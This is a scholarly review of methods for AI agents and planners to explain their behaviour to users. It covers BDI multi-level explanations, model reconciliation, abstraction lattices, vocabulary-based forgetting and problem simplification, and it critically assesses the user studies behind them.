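### Three accounts of one refusal

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that store information about the world as beliefs, the outcomes they should bring about as desires or goals, and the plans they have committed to as intentions. The programmer writes a library of plans, each with an event that triggers it, conditions for using it, and a list of actions and subgoals. When an event occurs, the agent adopts a plan with that trigger whose conditions hold according to the agent's beliefs. Subgoals trigger further plans, so the agent builds a hierarchy of plans as it acts. This structure suits explanation because, as Montese (2026) notes in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, people most often explain deliberate behavior by citing the intentions behind it.

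In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, a paper for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) propose explaining the same agent at three levels. In the longer journal version, Yan and colleagues (2025) illustrate these levels with a household robot that refuses to bring its owner another beer because the owner has reached a daily limit.

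| Level | Intended for | What it contains | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developers | Events in the programming language, such as reasoning cycles, messages and plan selection | A reasoning cycle starts, a message arrives, the agent selects a plan, sends a reply and removes the goal |
| Design | Software designers | Beliefs, goals, intentions and actions | The goal has no applicable plan, so the agent forms an intention to handle the failure and informs the owner |
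| Domain | End users and domain experts | Events from the system's requirements | The robot checks the request against the daily limit and refuses |

The program builds these accounts from a log of the agent's run. Yan and colleagues define each level as a tuple ⟨*E*, *b*, *ρ*⟩. *E* is the set of events that can appear at that level, *b* links each event to the lower-level events it summarizes, and *ρ* links each event to the events at the same level that explain it. A user can therefore follow an explanation without knowing the vocabulary of other levels.

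The higher levels give different information from the lower ones, not just a shorter version. The domain account contains the daily limit, which is what the owner needs to know, while the design account attributes the refusal to a plan for handling a failed goal. The levels can also seem to contradict each other. In the design account, the robot cannot accomplish the goal of the owner having a beer, but the implementation account ends with the agent removing that goal "because the goal is achieved", presumably because the plan for handling the failure ran to its end. A developer may understand this wording, but it would mislead the owner.

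Yan and colleagues have built only the implementation and design levels. For the domain level, someone has to decide which combinations of lower-level events count as "beer request refused", and the researchers acknowledge that different designers could decide differently. They have not yet tested the tool on users, and it cannot explain why an agent did not do something. *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Yan, Burattini and colleagues, extends the three levels to groups of agents. Its example questions include why a company lost the auction to lay the floors of a house.

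### When a home robot should explain an action

Yan and colleagues let the user choose which event to ask about. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, instead have the robot decide when to explain. In their example, a user asks a kitchen robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it.

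For each action, the robot stores a set of actions that the user expects to follow it. If the next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets explains every new pair of actions once, but a programmer can prevent explanations of obvious pairs, such as opening a door and going through it, by entering them beforehand. Each user can have separate sets. The method ignores the reason for an action, so if the robot later makes the same detour for a different reason, it will not explain the detour. The procedure as printed also compares only neighboring actions within one plan. It would therefore miss the paper's example, the trip to the dishwasher, because that trip is the first action of its plan, although the general rule covers it.

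To choose the content, the program collects the conditions for using the current plan and the plans above it. It then lists the coming actions up to the first one that changes any of these conditions. In the example, the conditions are that the cup is used, the dishwasher is closed and the robot is holding nothing. The listed actions are to go to the dishwasher and open it.

Wang and colleagues based this design on an online survey of 33 people from academic institutions. Participants read descriptions of unexpected robot actions in a kitchen, rated their surprise on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted an explanation. Across 120 responses, each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The uncertainty may be larger than this interval suggests, because each person gave several responses and Wang and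 colleagues mention no adjustment for this.

Participants also rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation, from 1 to 5.

| What the explanation contained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Key facts about the situation | 4.38 |
| Key facts and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

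The high-level goal scored barely better than a description of the action, perhaps because the user had usually given the robot its task, as in the dishwasher example, and learned nothing from hearing it again. Someone who walked in later might find the goal more useful. For the parcel robot, the ratings suggest that the receptionist would prefer "the battery is below 50%" to "fetching your parcel".

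The participants rated texts that the researchers had prepared, and Wang and colleagues tested their algorithms only in simulation. The algorithm cannot identify the key conditions. In the dishwasher example, it includes that the cup is used, which does not explain the detour. With more layers of plans, its output could grow into the long list of beliefs that participants rated lower. Cutting the list to one item may go too far, since Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found evidence that explanations with only one factor are too short.

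### Whether users recognize the programmer's hierarchy

All these methods rely on tasks that a programmer has named and grouped, and programmers disagree on how to group them. When Ghzouli and colleagues asked how finely practitioners divide behavior in their trees, 38% of answers favored high granularity, 34% moderate and 28% low. At an automotive company where the researchers helped introduce behavior trees, the team chose a level of detail that let it reuse existing code. That is a good engineering reason, but it is unrelated to how a person watching the robot would divide the task.

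Behavior trees do seem to help some people talk about robots. In the same survey, 57% of those who answered said communication in their projects had improved, and the other 43% had noticed no difference. One respondent said that less technical colleagues liked seeing the tree. Another found it easier to talk to other developers but saw no effect on less technical colleagues.

People who build a behavior tree may still not understand the robot that runs it. In *User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots* (2017), novices found behavior trees a practical way to program a robot, but their main difficulty was understanding what the robot would do and why. Unfamiliar grouping of tasks cannot fully explain this difficulty, because the novices had ordered the tasks themselves. They also needed to know what the robot could perceive and do.

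The kitchen survey supports the same conclusion, because participants gave low ratings to a goal that they probably recognized. The hierarchy may be more useful for finding relevant facts than for wording an explanation. Wang and colleagues use it this way when they search the plans above an action for conditions, but their program cannot determine which of those conditions the user already knows.

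## Fitting an explanation to what the user already knows

A robot that lists every condition behind an action will repeat much that its user already knows. To avoid this, it needs some record of the user's knowledge. Model reconciliation represents that knowledge as a second planning model and compares it with the planner's own. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced the approach in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They objected that earlier planners explained their plans in a "soliloquy", using only the planner's own model. Such explanations suit an expert who is debugging the planner, but other people may be reasoning from different facts.

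### Changing the user's model until the plan makes sense

Chakraborti and colleagues treat a planning model as a set of short statements. Each one gives a fact about the starting state, a fact in the goal, or a precondition, effect or cost of an action. An explanation is a set of changes to the user's model. Each change must add a statement from the planner's model or remove one that is not in it.

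The receptionist doesn't know that the parcel robot needs its battery above 50% to ride up, or that recharging brings the battery above 50%. If the robot tells her only the first fact, she will conclude that it cannot get upstairs, because she doesn't know how it could raise its charge. Once she knows both facts, the robot's five-step plan is the best one she can find.

Let π be the plan and *U*′ the user's model after the explanation. In that model, *C*(π, *U*′) is the cost of the plan and *C*\*(*U*′) is the cost of the best plan. An explanation is complete if *C*(π, *U*′) = *C*\*(*U*′), so that the user can find no better plan. A plan that does not work has infinite cost, so a complete explanation also shows that the plan works. An explanation can show that a plan works without being complete, because the user may still believe that a lower-cost plan exists. The 2017 paper's general definition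 of an explanation requires only that the gap between the two costs shrink, whereas Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, require the plan to become optimal.

Because every change has to agree with the planner's model, the planner cannot use falsehoods to persuade the user. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without this restriction could deceive people, and they leave the ethics of white lies to later research.

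### Complete, minimal and monotonic explanations

The paper's example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to carry a block to another place. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. The user knows that the robot can tuck its arm, and that a separate "crouch" action lowers the torso, but lacks three statements:

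- A: moving requires a tucked arm.
- B: moving requires a lowered torso.
- C: tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

If all actions cost the same, each combination of statements leads the user to expect the following.

| The user hears | The user then expects the robot to... | Is the robot's plan optimal for the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | move without preparation | No |
| A | tuck, then move | Yes |
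| B | crouch, then move | No |
| C | move without preparation | No |
| A and B | tuck, crouch, then move | No |
| A and C | tuck, then move | Yes |
| B and C | tuck or crouch, then move | Yes |
| A, B and C | tuck, then move | Yes |

Statement A alone is the minimally complete explanation, the shortest one that makes the plan look optimal to the user. But someone who has heard A and later learns B will think that the robot forgot to crouch. A monotonic explanation stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the user discovers. The shortest monotonic explanations here are A with C and B with C, and the second does not include A.

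A minimal explanation may be enough for a visitor who sees the robot once. A monotonic explanation is better suited to a colleague who works with the robot every day, because it protects against the confusion that later explanations of other plans might cause.

A planner could also list every difference between the two models, which is always complete but may be very long. It could instead list only the differences that concern actions in the plan, but this can include irrelevant differences and miss important ones. For example, if the user wrongly believed that Fetch could push the block across the floor, no statement about tucking or moving would correct that belief.

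To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts with the user's model, tries small sets of changes before larger ones, and checks after each change whether the plan has become optimal. For a monotonic explanation, it starts with the planner's model and removes as many statements as it can without making the plan look wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems from which they had randomly removed preconditions and effects. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences each, minimally complete explanations had two or three statements, and monotonic ones had three to five. In four delivery problems with five differences each, both kinds had four or five statements, so they were hardly shorter than a full list of the differences.

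The search also slows as the models diverge. Finding a minimal explanation for a block-stacking problem took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models had three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours when they had ten. Several explanations may tie for shortest, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

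All these results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the planner has the user's model, in the same format and at the same level of detail as its own. They also assume that the user can work out the best plan from a model as well as the planner can, which excludes people who have the facts but cannot reason through them.

### What people choose to explain

In a 2019 study with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues examined whether people would explain plans in this way themselves. The study used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which a robot inside a damaged building can see where rubble blocks the way, while its commander outside has an old map. The researchers chose this setting partly because rescue teams start with a shared blueprint, which makes the study's main assumption plausible. The assumption is less plausible for a receptionist and a delivery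 robot, who have no such common starting point.

Twenty-two participants played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map and the commander's map side by side, and marked changes on the commander's map to convince the commander that the plan was correct and optimal. Ten were told to use as little information as they needed, and the other 12 could mark as much as they liked.

Chakraborti and colleagues had predicted that people would leave out differences that did not affect the plan. Instead, the 12 participants without a limit clearly preferred to mark every difference, perhaps because the maps differed in only a few places. This result weakens the case for always giving the shortest explanation, at least when the full list is short.

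The researchers had shown participants how to mark a map beforehand, so the experiment does not show that people would think to correct someone's model without a prompt. It also measured only what people chose to tell a teammate. A separate experiment with 27 people examined how people who receive explanations judge a robot's plans.

### Reconciling two sets of logical statements

In *A Logic-based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2023) replace the two planning models with two sets of logical statements, *P* for the planner and *U* for the user. The user questions a claim that follows from *P* but not from *U*, such as the claim that the plan is valid. An explanation *ε* is a part of *P* that implies the claim by itself. The user adds *ε* to *U* and gives up a set *γ* of earlier beliefs that contradict *ε*, which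 leaves (*U* ∪ *ε*) \ *γ*.

The paper's small abstract example has a close counterpart in the parcel robot. The planner has four statements:

- The battery is low.
- It is morning.
- If the battery is low, the robot cannot ride up.
- If the battery is low and it is morning, the robot cannot ride up.

The robot can use either the first and third statements or the first, second and fourth to explain why it is not riding the lift up. Both explanations are logically correct. But to accept the second, a user who believes it is afternoon would also have to change their mind about the time of day, which has no bearing on the lift.

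The program chooses between such explanations with a cost function. The function can count all the statements in an explanation, count only those that are new to the user, or add up their lengths. If the user already knows that the battery is low, the first explanation has two statements, one of them new. The choice of cost function matters when a long explanation consists mostly of familiar statements and a shorter one consists entirely of statements new to the user.

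In most tests, the 2017 search was faster than the logical method. The logical method did better when explanations were long, because its running time depends mainly on the size of the planning problem. In one block-stacking problem with a six-statement explanation, the logical method took 30 seconds and the 2017 search took 869.

The logical method can also explain why a plan is valid without showing that it is optimal. It also applies to hybrid systems, in which quantities such as speed or water level change continuously. (Hybrid planning, which combines causal links with task hierarchies, is unrelated.) Sarwar uses model reconciliation in hybrid systems to explain why a problem has no solution, with warehouse automation and water-level monitoring as test cases.

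### When the planner does not know the user's model

A delivery robot rarely has a record of what a particular receptionist knows. In *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) therefore assume only that the user's model is an abstraction of the planner's, meaning that the user may lack some facts but is right about the rest. The designer lists the facts users might lack, and the planner uses the foil to work out which one to explain. This method, called hierarchical expertise-level modeling, extends their 2018 work on the Mars rover.

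The models a user might have form a lattice, a network ordered from detailed to abstract. The planner's full model is at the bottom, and each step up removes one fact. A model near the top represents someone who knows little about the task. If users might lack any combination of *n* facts, the lattice contains 2ⁿ models.

The rover plans to recharge at the lander before it drives to the rock, because sampling requires a battery above 75%. The paper's lattice involves five facts, but two are enough to show the method: whether the battery is above 75%, and whether the solar panels are active. Both are false at the start.

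A novice asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock and take the sample. An engineer, who has thought about energy, asks why it doesn't drive to the rock, charge from its solar cells there, and then take the sample. Each of these suggested alternatives, or foils, works in two of the four possible models.

| Facts in the user's model | Does the novice's foil work? | Does the engineer's foil work? |
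|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Solar panels only | Yes | No |
| Battery only | No | Yes |
| Both (the planner's model) | No | No |

People propose foils they expect to work, so the planner can rule out every model in which the foil fails. The novice's foil leaves the first two models in the table, and the engineer's leaves the first and third. The engineer obviously knows about the battery, or there would be no reason to charge it. The method doesn't use this clue because it checks only whether a foil works, and the engineer's foil also works in the model of someone who thinks charging is pointless.

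Among the remaining candidates, the planner needs only the most abstract ones, which make up the minimal abstracting set. For both foils, this set contains just the model with neither fact. If a lattice has a single model at the top, the set always contains only that model, because a foil that works in the user's model also works in every more abstract one. The lattice can have several models at the top if the designer has excluded some combinations of missing facts. In the paper's own rover lattice, the novice's foil leaves two of these top models as candidates.

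The planner then looks for facts that make the foil fail in every model in the minimal abstracting set. The user's real model is one of these models or a more detailed version of one, and this remains true when the planner adds the same facts to both. A plan that fails in an abstract model also fails in any more detailed version of it, so the foil must fail in the user's real model once the facts are added.

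For the novice, the planner chooses the battery fact. The rover explains that sampling requires a battery above 75%, that its charge is now too low, and that a stop at the lander will recharge it. The engineer's foil includes charging, so the engineer needs the fact about the solar panels instead. The rover can charge from its solar cells only if the panels are active, and they are not.

Sreedharan and colleagues prove that an explanation designed for the least informed candidate does not tell better-informed users too much, provided that the abstract models are made by simply deleting facts. Whether a fact is true at any point in a plan depends only on its starting value and on the earlier actions that changed it. Adding a fact therefore rules out the same foils whatever else the user knows. The user's model cannot already contain a fact that rules out the foil, because the foil works in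 that model. The least demanding explanation for the minimal abstracting set is thus also the least demanding for the real user, and a single foil never requires more than one fact.

### Answering several foils at once

A user may propose several foils that fail for different reasons. Someone who asks both the novice's and the engineer's questions about the rover needs both facts. When there are many foils and facts, the planner has to find the smallest set of facts that rules out all the foils.

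This is a form of the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of available groups that together include every item in a collection. The foils are the items, and each fact corresponds to the group of foils that it defeats. Sreedharan and colleagues show that any set cover problem can be turned into an explanation problem with one foil for each item and one fact for each group, so a method that always solved the explanation problem quickly would also solve set cover quickly. Deciding whether *k* facts are enough is therefore NP-complete.

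They offer a greedy algorithm as a faster alternative. The cost of a fact is the number of statements that the user would have to learn about it. At each step, the algorithm chooses the fact with the lowest cost per foil that it newly defeats. Suppose that there are two foils and three facts:

- The first fact defeats both foils and takes five statements to explain.
- The second defeats only the first foil and takes two statements.
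- The third defeats only the second foil and takes four statements.

The algorithm starts with the second fact, which takes 2 statements per foil, while the first fact takes 2.5. It then adds the third fact, for a total of six statements, although the first fact alone would have taken five.

According to the paper, a greedy explanation costs at most ln *k* times the lowest possible cost, where *k* is the largest number of foils that any one fact defeats. This cannot be right when *k* is 1 or 2, because ln 1 = 0 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which would put the limit below the lowest possible cost. The usual factor for greedy set cover is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*k*, which is at most 1 + ln *k*. In the example, this factor allows a cost of up to 7.5.

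In tests, greedy explanations were nearly as short as the shortest possible ones. For rover problems with four foils, they averaged 11.4 statements and took 49 seconds to compute, compared with 10.9 statements and 204 seconds for an exact search. Explaining every fact the user might not have known would have taken about 193 statements.

Some facts are also harder to understand than others. A robot that puts away groceries may leave a medicine bottle off the kitchen shelf because medicines belong in the medicine cabinet, or because its arm cannot reach the shelf with that grip. A designer can place facts about grips and joints lower in the lattice. The planner then penalizes these facts, so it uses them only when simpler facts would not answer the question.

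The lattice also works for foils that would succeed but at a higher cost than the plan, such as stacking a block that the user doesn't know is heavy. The greedy algorithm's guarantee no longer applies, because it may take two facts together to raise the foil's cost above the plan's.

A complete explanation in model reconciliation leaves the user with no better alternative. The lattice method rules out only the foils the user has proposed. This keeps its explanations short, but the user may then propose another foil.

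### Users with false beliefs

A user can be wrong about a fact rather than unaware of it. Suppose the receptionist knows about the 50% threshold but thinks the robot's battery is at 80%. She would propose the same foil as someone who has never thought about the battery, so the foil no longer shows which facts are in her model.

Sreedharan and colleagues deal with this by assuming the user might be wrong about any fact in the planning model. The planner finds a fact that defeats the foil and explains everything about it: whether it is true at the start, which actions require it, and which actions change it. The receptionist then understands that fact correctly, which is enough to defeat her foil, whatever she gets wrong about other facts.

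The explanation may be longer than necessary. The receptionist hears that the battery is not above 50%, that it must be above 50% to ride up, and that recharging will fix this. She already knew the last two, so a planner that had her model would have told her only the first. The guarantee also applies only to defeating foils, and only if the user's model contains no facts missing from the planner's.

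### An experiment with a box-pushing game

Sreedharan and colleagues tested whether people find a more abstract planning model easier to work with. They asked 28 students to play a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes to marked positions. In this version, the player first had to turn on a switch. The students had five minutes to finish. They knew which actions were available but not what the actions did or required.

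Whenever a player tried an invalid action, the game showed an explanation with the current state, the failed condition, and a description of the relevant actions. For 14 students, the explanation used the full planning model. For the other 14, it used an abstract model built around one failed condition, which the program chose at random, and conditions from earlier failures. The students then rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that combines six ratings.

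| Average result | Full model | Abstract model |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 200.9 seconds | 163.5 seconds |
| Total workload (lower is better) | 10.1 | 8.4 |
| Part due to mental demand | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Part due to concern about performance | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Sreedharan and colleagues describe the differences as "significant", especially for mental demand, but they report no statistical test and no measure of how much individual results varied. With 14 people in each group, a few slow players could account for much of the 37-second gap. The abstract explanations also contained less text, so the students may have benefited from reading less rather than from abstraction itself.

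The game differs from plan explanation in that players received help after their own invalid moves and had no plan from a planner to understand or question. The experiment did not test whether they could predict what a planner would do. All of them started without knowing the rules, so the results cannot show whether novices and experts benefit from different levels of detail.

### Using words that the user knows

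Other researchers have tried to tailor explanations without a full model of the user. In *Not all users are the same*, Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021) criticize both explanations that ignore the user's background and methods that need a specific model of each user. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* trains a simple labeling model to predict which information would help the user. In *Mind the Prompt*, a language model has to infer what a user knows from a profile such as "non-expert".

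Vasileiou and Yeoh, in *PLEASE* (2023), start from the user's vocabulary, the set of task-related terms the user knows. They argue that a planner will give long explanations if it assumes the user knows too little, and explanations that make no sense to the user if it assumes too much. A vocabulary requires less information than a full model, because it can include terms whose role in the task the user does not understand. The planner can combine the vocabulary with whatever it confidently knows about the user's beliefs.

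Their program takes a logical explanation and removes unfamiliar terms through an operation called forgetting. To forget a term, it combines the statements that contain the term, keeps the conclusions that no longer mention it, and deletes the originals. The parcel robot might start with this explanation of why it has to recharge:

1. The state of charge is 41%.
2. The parcel is upstairs.
3. If the state of charge is 41%, the battery is too low for the lift.
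4. If the parcel is upstairs and the battery is too low for the lift, the robot has to recharge first.

If the program forgets the state of charge, statements 1 and 3 combine into "the battery is too low for the lift". The other two statements remain, and the shorter, less technical explanation still implies that the robot has to recharge.

When the program forgets a term, every conclusion that does not contain the term still follows. Deleting a fact in the lattice does not guarantee this. For example, the receptionist's four-step foil starts to work when the planner deletes the battery fact. Forgetting can also shorten very general rules. To explain why a truck cannot drive to two places at once, a planner might cite the rule that only one action can happen at a time. In logical form, this rule mentions every action in the problem. Forgetting every action except the two trips leaves a short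 rule that they cannot happen at once.

Forgetting can also remove the reason from an explanation. If the program then forgets that the battery is too low for the lift, two statements remain: the parcel is upstairs, and if the parcel is upstairs, the robot has to recharge first. The conclusion still follows, but the receptionist does not learn why a parcel upstairs should require a recharge. If the program forgot everything else, only the claim she questioned would remain.

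Vasileiou and Yeoh guard against this with a program that never forgets terms in the user's vocabulary or in the claim itself. It forgets other terms only until the explanation is within the user's length limit. If the receptionist's vocabulary includes "battery too low for the lift" but not "state of charge", a limit of three statements gives her the useful version. If it includes neither term and her limit is two, she gets the version without a reason. She may then need to learn a new term, which will make the explanation longer.

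## Simplifying the problem for users who cannot follow the full reasoning

A new term or a missing fact helps only if the user can work out what follows from it. The receptionist can do this for the parcel robot's five-step plan. But if the robot had twenty parcels to deliver and displayed its planned order, she could know every distance and battery rule and still be unable to tell whether a quicker order exists, because twenty deliveries can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Model reconciliation would not help her, since she would already have all the facts.

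Krarup and colleagues define a person's planning capability separately from their planning model. The capability is a partial function from planning models to plans, so a person may have a model but find no plan for it. This capability depends on how well the person understands the model and how much patience and effort they are willing to spend.

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest three ways to help someone who has the facts but cannot reason through them: let the person ask about a specific alternative, simplify the problem, or show an example. They acknowledge that these ideas come from techniques for reducing a computer's workload, and that researchers are far from having an accurate model of how people reason about plans.

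### Turning a question into a limit

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, combine the three ideas in one method. Their method handles actions whose outcomes depend on chance, so the planner computes a policy instead of a fixed sequence of steps. They assume that the planner always finds the best policy and that the user starts with no information about the planner's model.

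The program first turns the user's question into a criterion, which is a limit that no policy can beat. There are three kinds:

- No policy costs less than a given amount.
- No policy has any chance of reaching the goal.
- No policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability.

Let Comp(*M*, *κ*) be the time someone needs to establish whether criterion *κ* holds in model *M*, or ∞ if they cannot. An inferential gap exists when this time differs between the planner and the user, and the method applies when the user needs longer. The program looks for a simplified model in which *κ* still holds and the user can establish this as quickly as possible. The explanation consists of the criterion, the simplified model and a witness, extra information that shows why the criterion holds.

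Suppose the receptionist asks why she cannot have her parcel within ten minutes. The robot could replace the goal of delivering the parcel with the goal of reaching the third floor, which every delivery requires. Recharging and riding up already take 13 minutes, so she can check that ten is too few without thinking about the rest of the plan. This simplification would not explain why she cannot have the parcel within 15 minutes, because the robot can reach the third floor in that time even though the full plan takes 18.

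### The robot without a whisk

In the paper's main example, a user asks a household robot to bake a cake, the robot replies that it can't, and the user asks why. The robot's planner has searched through possible tasks and arm movements and found no policy with any chance of success, but a record of that search would not help the user. The robot can't bake the cake because it has no whisk. Sreedharan and colleagues use four kinds of simplification to reduce the problem to that fact.

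| Simplification | What changes in the model | In the cake example |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping facts (state abstraction) | Some state facts disappear | The user hears nothing about arm movements or bubbles in the batter |
| Treating chance outcomes as certain (determinization) | Each possible outcome of an action becomes a separate action that always has that outcome | Mixing can no longer fail through bad luck |
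| Pruning irrelevant actions (local approximation) | Actions and facts with no bearing on the question disappear | The user hears nothing about industrial mixers, which the robot could use only in a cake factory |
| Splitting off a subgoal (decomposition) | Something that every successful attempt must achieve replaces the goal | "Make batter" replaces "bake a cake" |

In the full model, mixing produces plain batter half the time, batter with bubbles a quarter of the time, and no batter otherwise. Dropping the fact about bubbles merges the first two outcomes, so mixing now produces batter with probability 3/4. Treating outcomes as certain then gives a mixing action that always produces batter, though it still requires a whisk.

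To prune actions, the program collects the facts that are true at the start, then repeatedly adds the effects of every action whose preconditions are in the collection, never removing a fact. It never adds the fact of being in a cake factory, so it can delete the action that uses the industrial mixer. To find subgoals, the program looks for landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in every successful attempt. Finding all landmarks is as hard as planning in general, but fast methods can find some of them.

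Simplification leaves the user with a small model in which the robot has to make batter and needs a whisk to mix it. The witness is a hypothetical attempt that stops at the mixing step because there is no whisk. A witness can also be a proof, usually with some steps omitted, or a counterfactual, such as a similar task that the robot could complete.

A single failed attempt is easy to follow, but it does not prove that all others would fail. Here the user can work out that they would, because the simplified model contains no way to make batter without a whisk. If the model contained five ways to make batter, the user might reasonably ask about the other four.

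### What the simplifications preserve

A simplification *T* is sound for a criterion *κ* if *κ* holds in the original model *M* whenever it holds in the simplified model *T*(*M*). Sreedharan and colleagues call a simplification universally sound if this is true of every criterion, and they prove it for specific versions of all four. The proofs depend on the simplifications being optimistic. If *J*\*(*M*) is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal and *P*\*(*M*) is the highest probability of reaching it, then

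*J*\*(*T*(*M*)) ≤ *J*\*(*M*) and *P*\*(*T*(*M*)) ≥ *P*\*(*M*).

A robot that cannot make batter with a perfectly reliable mixing action therefore cannot make it with an unreliable one.

A simplified model can be sound and still fail to answer the question. If the robot had a whisk and the user asked why it makes batter only three quarters of the time, a model in which mixing always works could not explain this. The program therefore checks the criterion again after each simplification and keeps only the simplifications that preserve it.

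The program starts with a model that contains only the facts in the goal, adds facts until the criterion holds, and then tries the other three simplifications, because trying every combination would take too long. It uses a standard solver's time as a substitute for the time a person would need, which it cannot compute. On a set of elevator problems, simplification cut the solver's average time from 58 seconds to about one. On a set of air travel problems, it cut the time from 534 seconds to about one, but finding the simplified model took more than three hours. These tests show only that the problems became easier for a computer.

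### Naming the first subgoal out of reach

*Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier method for tasks that have no solution. The method draws on psychological research suggesting that people divide tasks into subgoals. In one example, a woman asks for a taxi to collect her and three friends, and the booking system replies that she needs two taxis. A new city rule limits each taxi to two passengers, and every plan with a single taxi would at some point require it to hold three.

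The program cannot find this subgoal by comparing plans for the task, because no such plans exist. But the woman expected the task to be possible, so plans must exist in her model. The method uses the lattice of more and less detailed models to find them:

1. It finds the most abstract model in which the task is still impossible.
2. It moves up to a slightly more abstract model, where plans do exist, and extracts an ordered list of landmarks.
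3. It returns to the first model and tests the landmarks in order, until it finds one that the planner cannot reach after the earlier ones.

The landmarks from the second step are also necessary in more detailed models, since any plan that works in a detailed model also works in the abstract one.

The paper applies this to a rover that must collect a rock sample and a soil sample. The operator, whose map does not show rough terrain, asks why the rover doesn't take the rock from waypoint 4 and the soil from waypoint 7. The program adds the operator's request to the task as a requirement. If the model leaves out the terrain, the task is possible and every plan goes through waypoint 4, but with the terrain included, the rover cannot get there. The explanation tells the operator that the rover cannot cross certain areas and that this makes the subgoal of reaching waypoint 4 impossible.

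Explanations of this kind can still be far too long for anyone to take in. They averaged 6 statements on a set of satellite problems, compared with about 44 for the full model, but 843 on a set of purchasing problems, compared with 881 for the full model.

In two studies, participants chose which explanation they preferred for a package delivery that could not meet a customer's request. In the first, 95% of 39 participants preferred an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal, with or without an example, to a list of three failed plans. In the second, about 75% of roughly 60 participants preferred an explanation that named the subgoal to one that only showed a failed plan. The second result is weaker than it looks because two of the three options named the subgoal, so random choices would have produced 67%. About 44% wanted both the subgoal and a failed plan. Neither study tested whether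 the explanations helped people understand the problem.

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) extends the idea to systems with continuously changing quantities. In its example, a rover crosses a grid of 25 numbered cells, and its battery drains faster on slopes and while it collects samples. The program first ignores the battery and finds the cells that every route must visit, in order: 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14. It then adds the battery back and finds that cell 13 is the first of these the rover cannot reach. This locates the failure, but an operator also needs to be told that the battery is the cause. The result covers only plans up to a chosen number of actions.

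Sarwar and Ray contrast such explanations with two other responses to an impossible task. One is a formal certificate of impossibility, which is better suited to automatic checking than to human readers. The other is an "excuse", a change that would make the task possible. For the cake, an excuse could be giving the robot a whisk. That is a good explanation here, but Sreedharan and colleagues argue that in complex problems an excuse may not be enough for the user to understand why the original task was impossible.

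### Testing the simplifications on 180 people

For the 2025 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 180 people online, 30 for each of six versions of an explanation. Participants read a dialogue in which a system estimates how long a trip to board a flight will take, and the user asks why it can't take an hour. The answer describes a model of the trip and gives one example of how it could go. Participants then chose from five suggestions for speeding up the trip, two of which were correct. They had 15 minutes for the quiz, and the two fastest people in a group to answer everything correctly could earn a bonus.

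The full model has 11 actions, four of which have chance outcomes. The fully simplified version keeps six facts, treats outcomes as certain, and explains only why the traveler cannot reach the airport terminal within an hour. Four other versions each leave out one simplification. The researchers excluded people who ran out of time or failed a question checking whether they had read the instructions. Average times include only people who chose at least one correct answer.

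| Version | Characters of text | People kept | Correct | Average time (seconds) | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four simplifications | 1,493 | 27 | 22 | 238 | 85% |
| Chance outcomes left in | 1,805 | 27 | 23 | 281 | 81% |
| Irrelevant actions left in | 2,274 | 27 | 24 | 370 | 81% |
| No subgoal | 2,429 | 24 | 17 | 249 | 67% |
| No facts dropped | 3,211 | 24 | 20 | 300 | 67% |
| Full model | 4,596 | 21 | 18 | 394 | 90% |

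People answered faster with all four simplifications than with the full model, taking 238 seconds rather than 394 (p = 0.0004). Reading time explains some of this 156-second difference and could explain most of it. The full explanation was about 3,100 characters longer, or roughly 500 words, which takes about two minutes to read at an ordinary speed.

Length does not explain all the differences between the groups, though. The version with no facts dropped was about 900 characters longer than the one with irrelevant actions, yet people finished it 70 seconds sooner on average. Comparing the version with irrelevant actions to the version with no subgoal is even clearer, because both contained the same description of the model. In the first, the example trip ended at the terminal, so actions such as checking in luggage were irrelevant to the question. In the second, the trip continued until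 the traveler boarded the flight, so those actions mattered.

The irrelevant actions seem to have slowed people down. People took 370 seconds on average, though 24 of 27 answered correctly. Without the subgoal, only 17 of 24 answered correctly, and those who did took 249 seconds on average. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that reasoning about a longer trip led people to wrong conclusions. The 249-second average may also make the version without the subgoal look easier than it was, because it leaves out everyone who answered incorrectly.

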